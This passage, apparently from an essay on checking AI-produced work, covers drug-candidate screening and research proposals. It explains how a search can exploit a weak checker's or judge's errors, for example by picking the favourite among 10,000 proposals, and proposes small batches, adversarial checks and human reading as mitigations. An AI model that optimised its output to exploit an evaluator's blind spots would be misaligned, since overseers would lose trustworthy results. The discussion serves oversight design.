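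In a search for useful molecules, even a weak checker can save a lot of work if a better one then tests what it accepts. Suppose one molecule in 10,000 has the desired effect and a computer model has the error rates from the first example. Over 99% of the molecules it accepts will be useless, but the laboratory will need to test only about 101 instead of 10,000. Those numbers don't hold if the search exploits the model's mistakes, and the laboratory might then test 100 molecules that all fail for the same reason. Testing in small batches would reveal the problem sooner and allow the model to be corrected after each batch. An opponent could also look for known hazards before the laboratory spends money on a candidate.

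A research direction is the hardest of the four to check, because the results may take years and a project can fail for reasons unrelated to the original idea. Agents could draft proposals together, and debates could test specific claims within them, such as whether someone has already tried the method or whether the necessary data exist. The decision would still depend on someone's judgement of what is worth doing. Since nobody knows how often that judgement is wrong, it would be risky to have a system write 10,000 proposals and pick the one the judge likes most. Choosing from a handful of proposals by agents with different starting points would be less likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and people could read each proposal in full.
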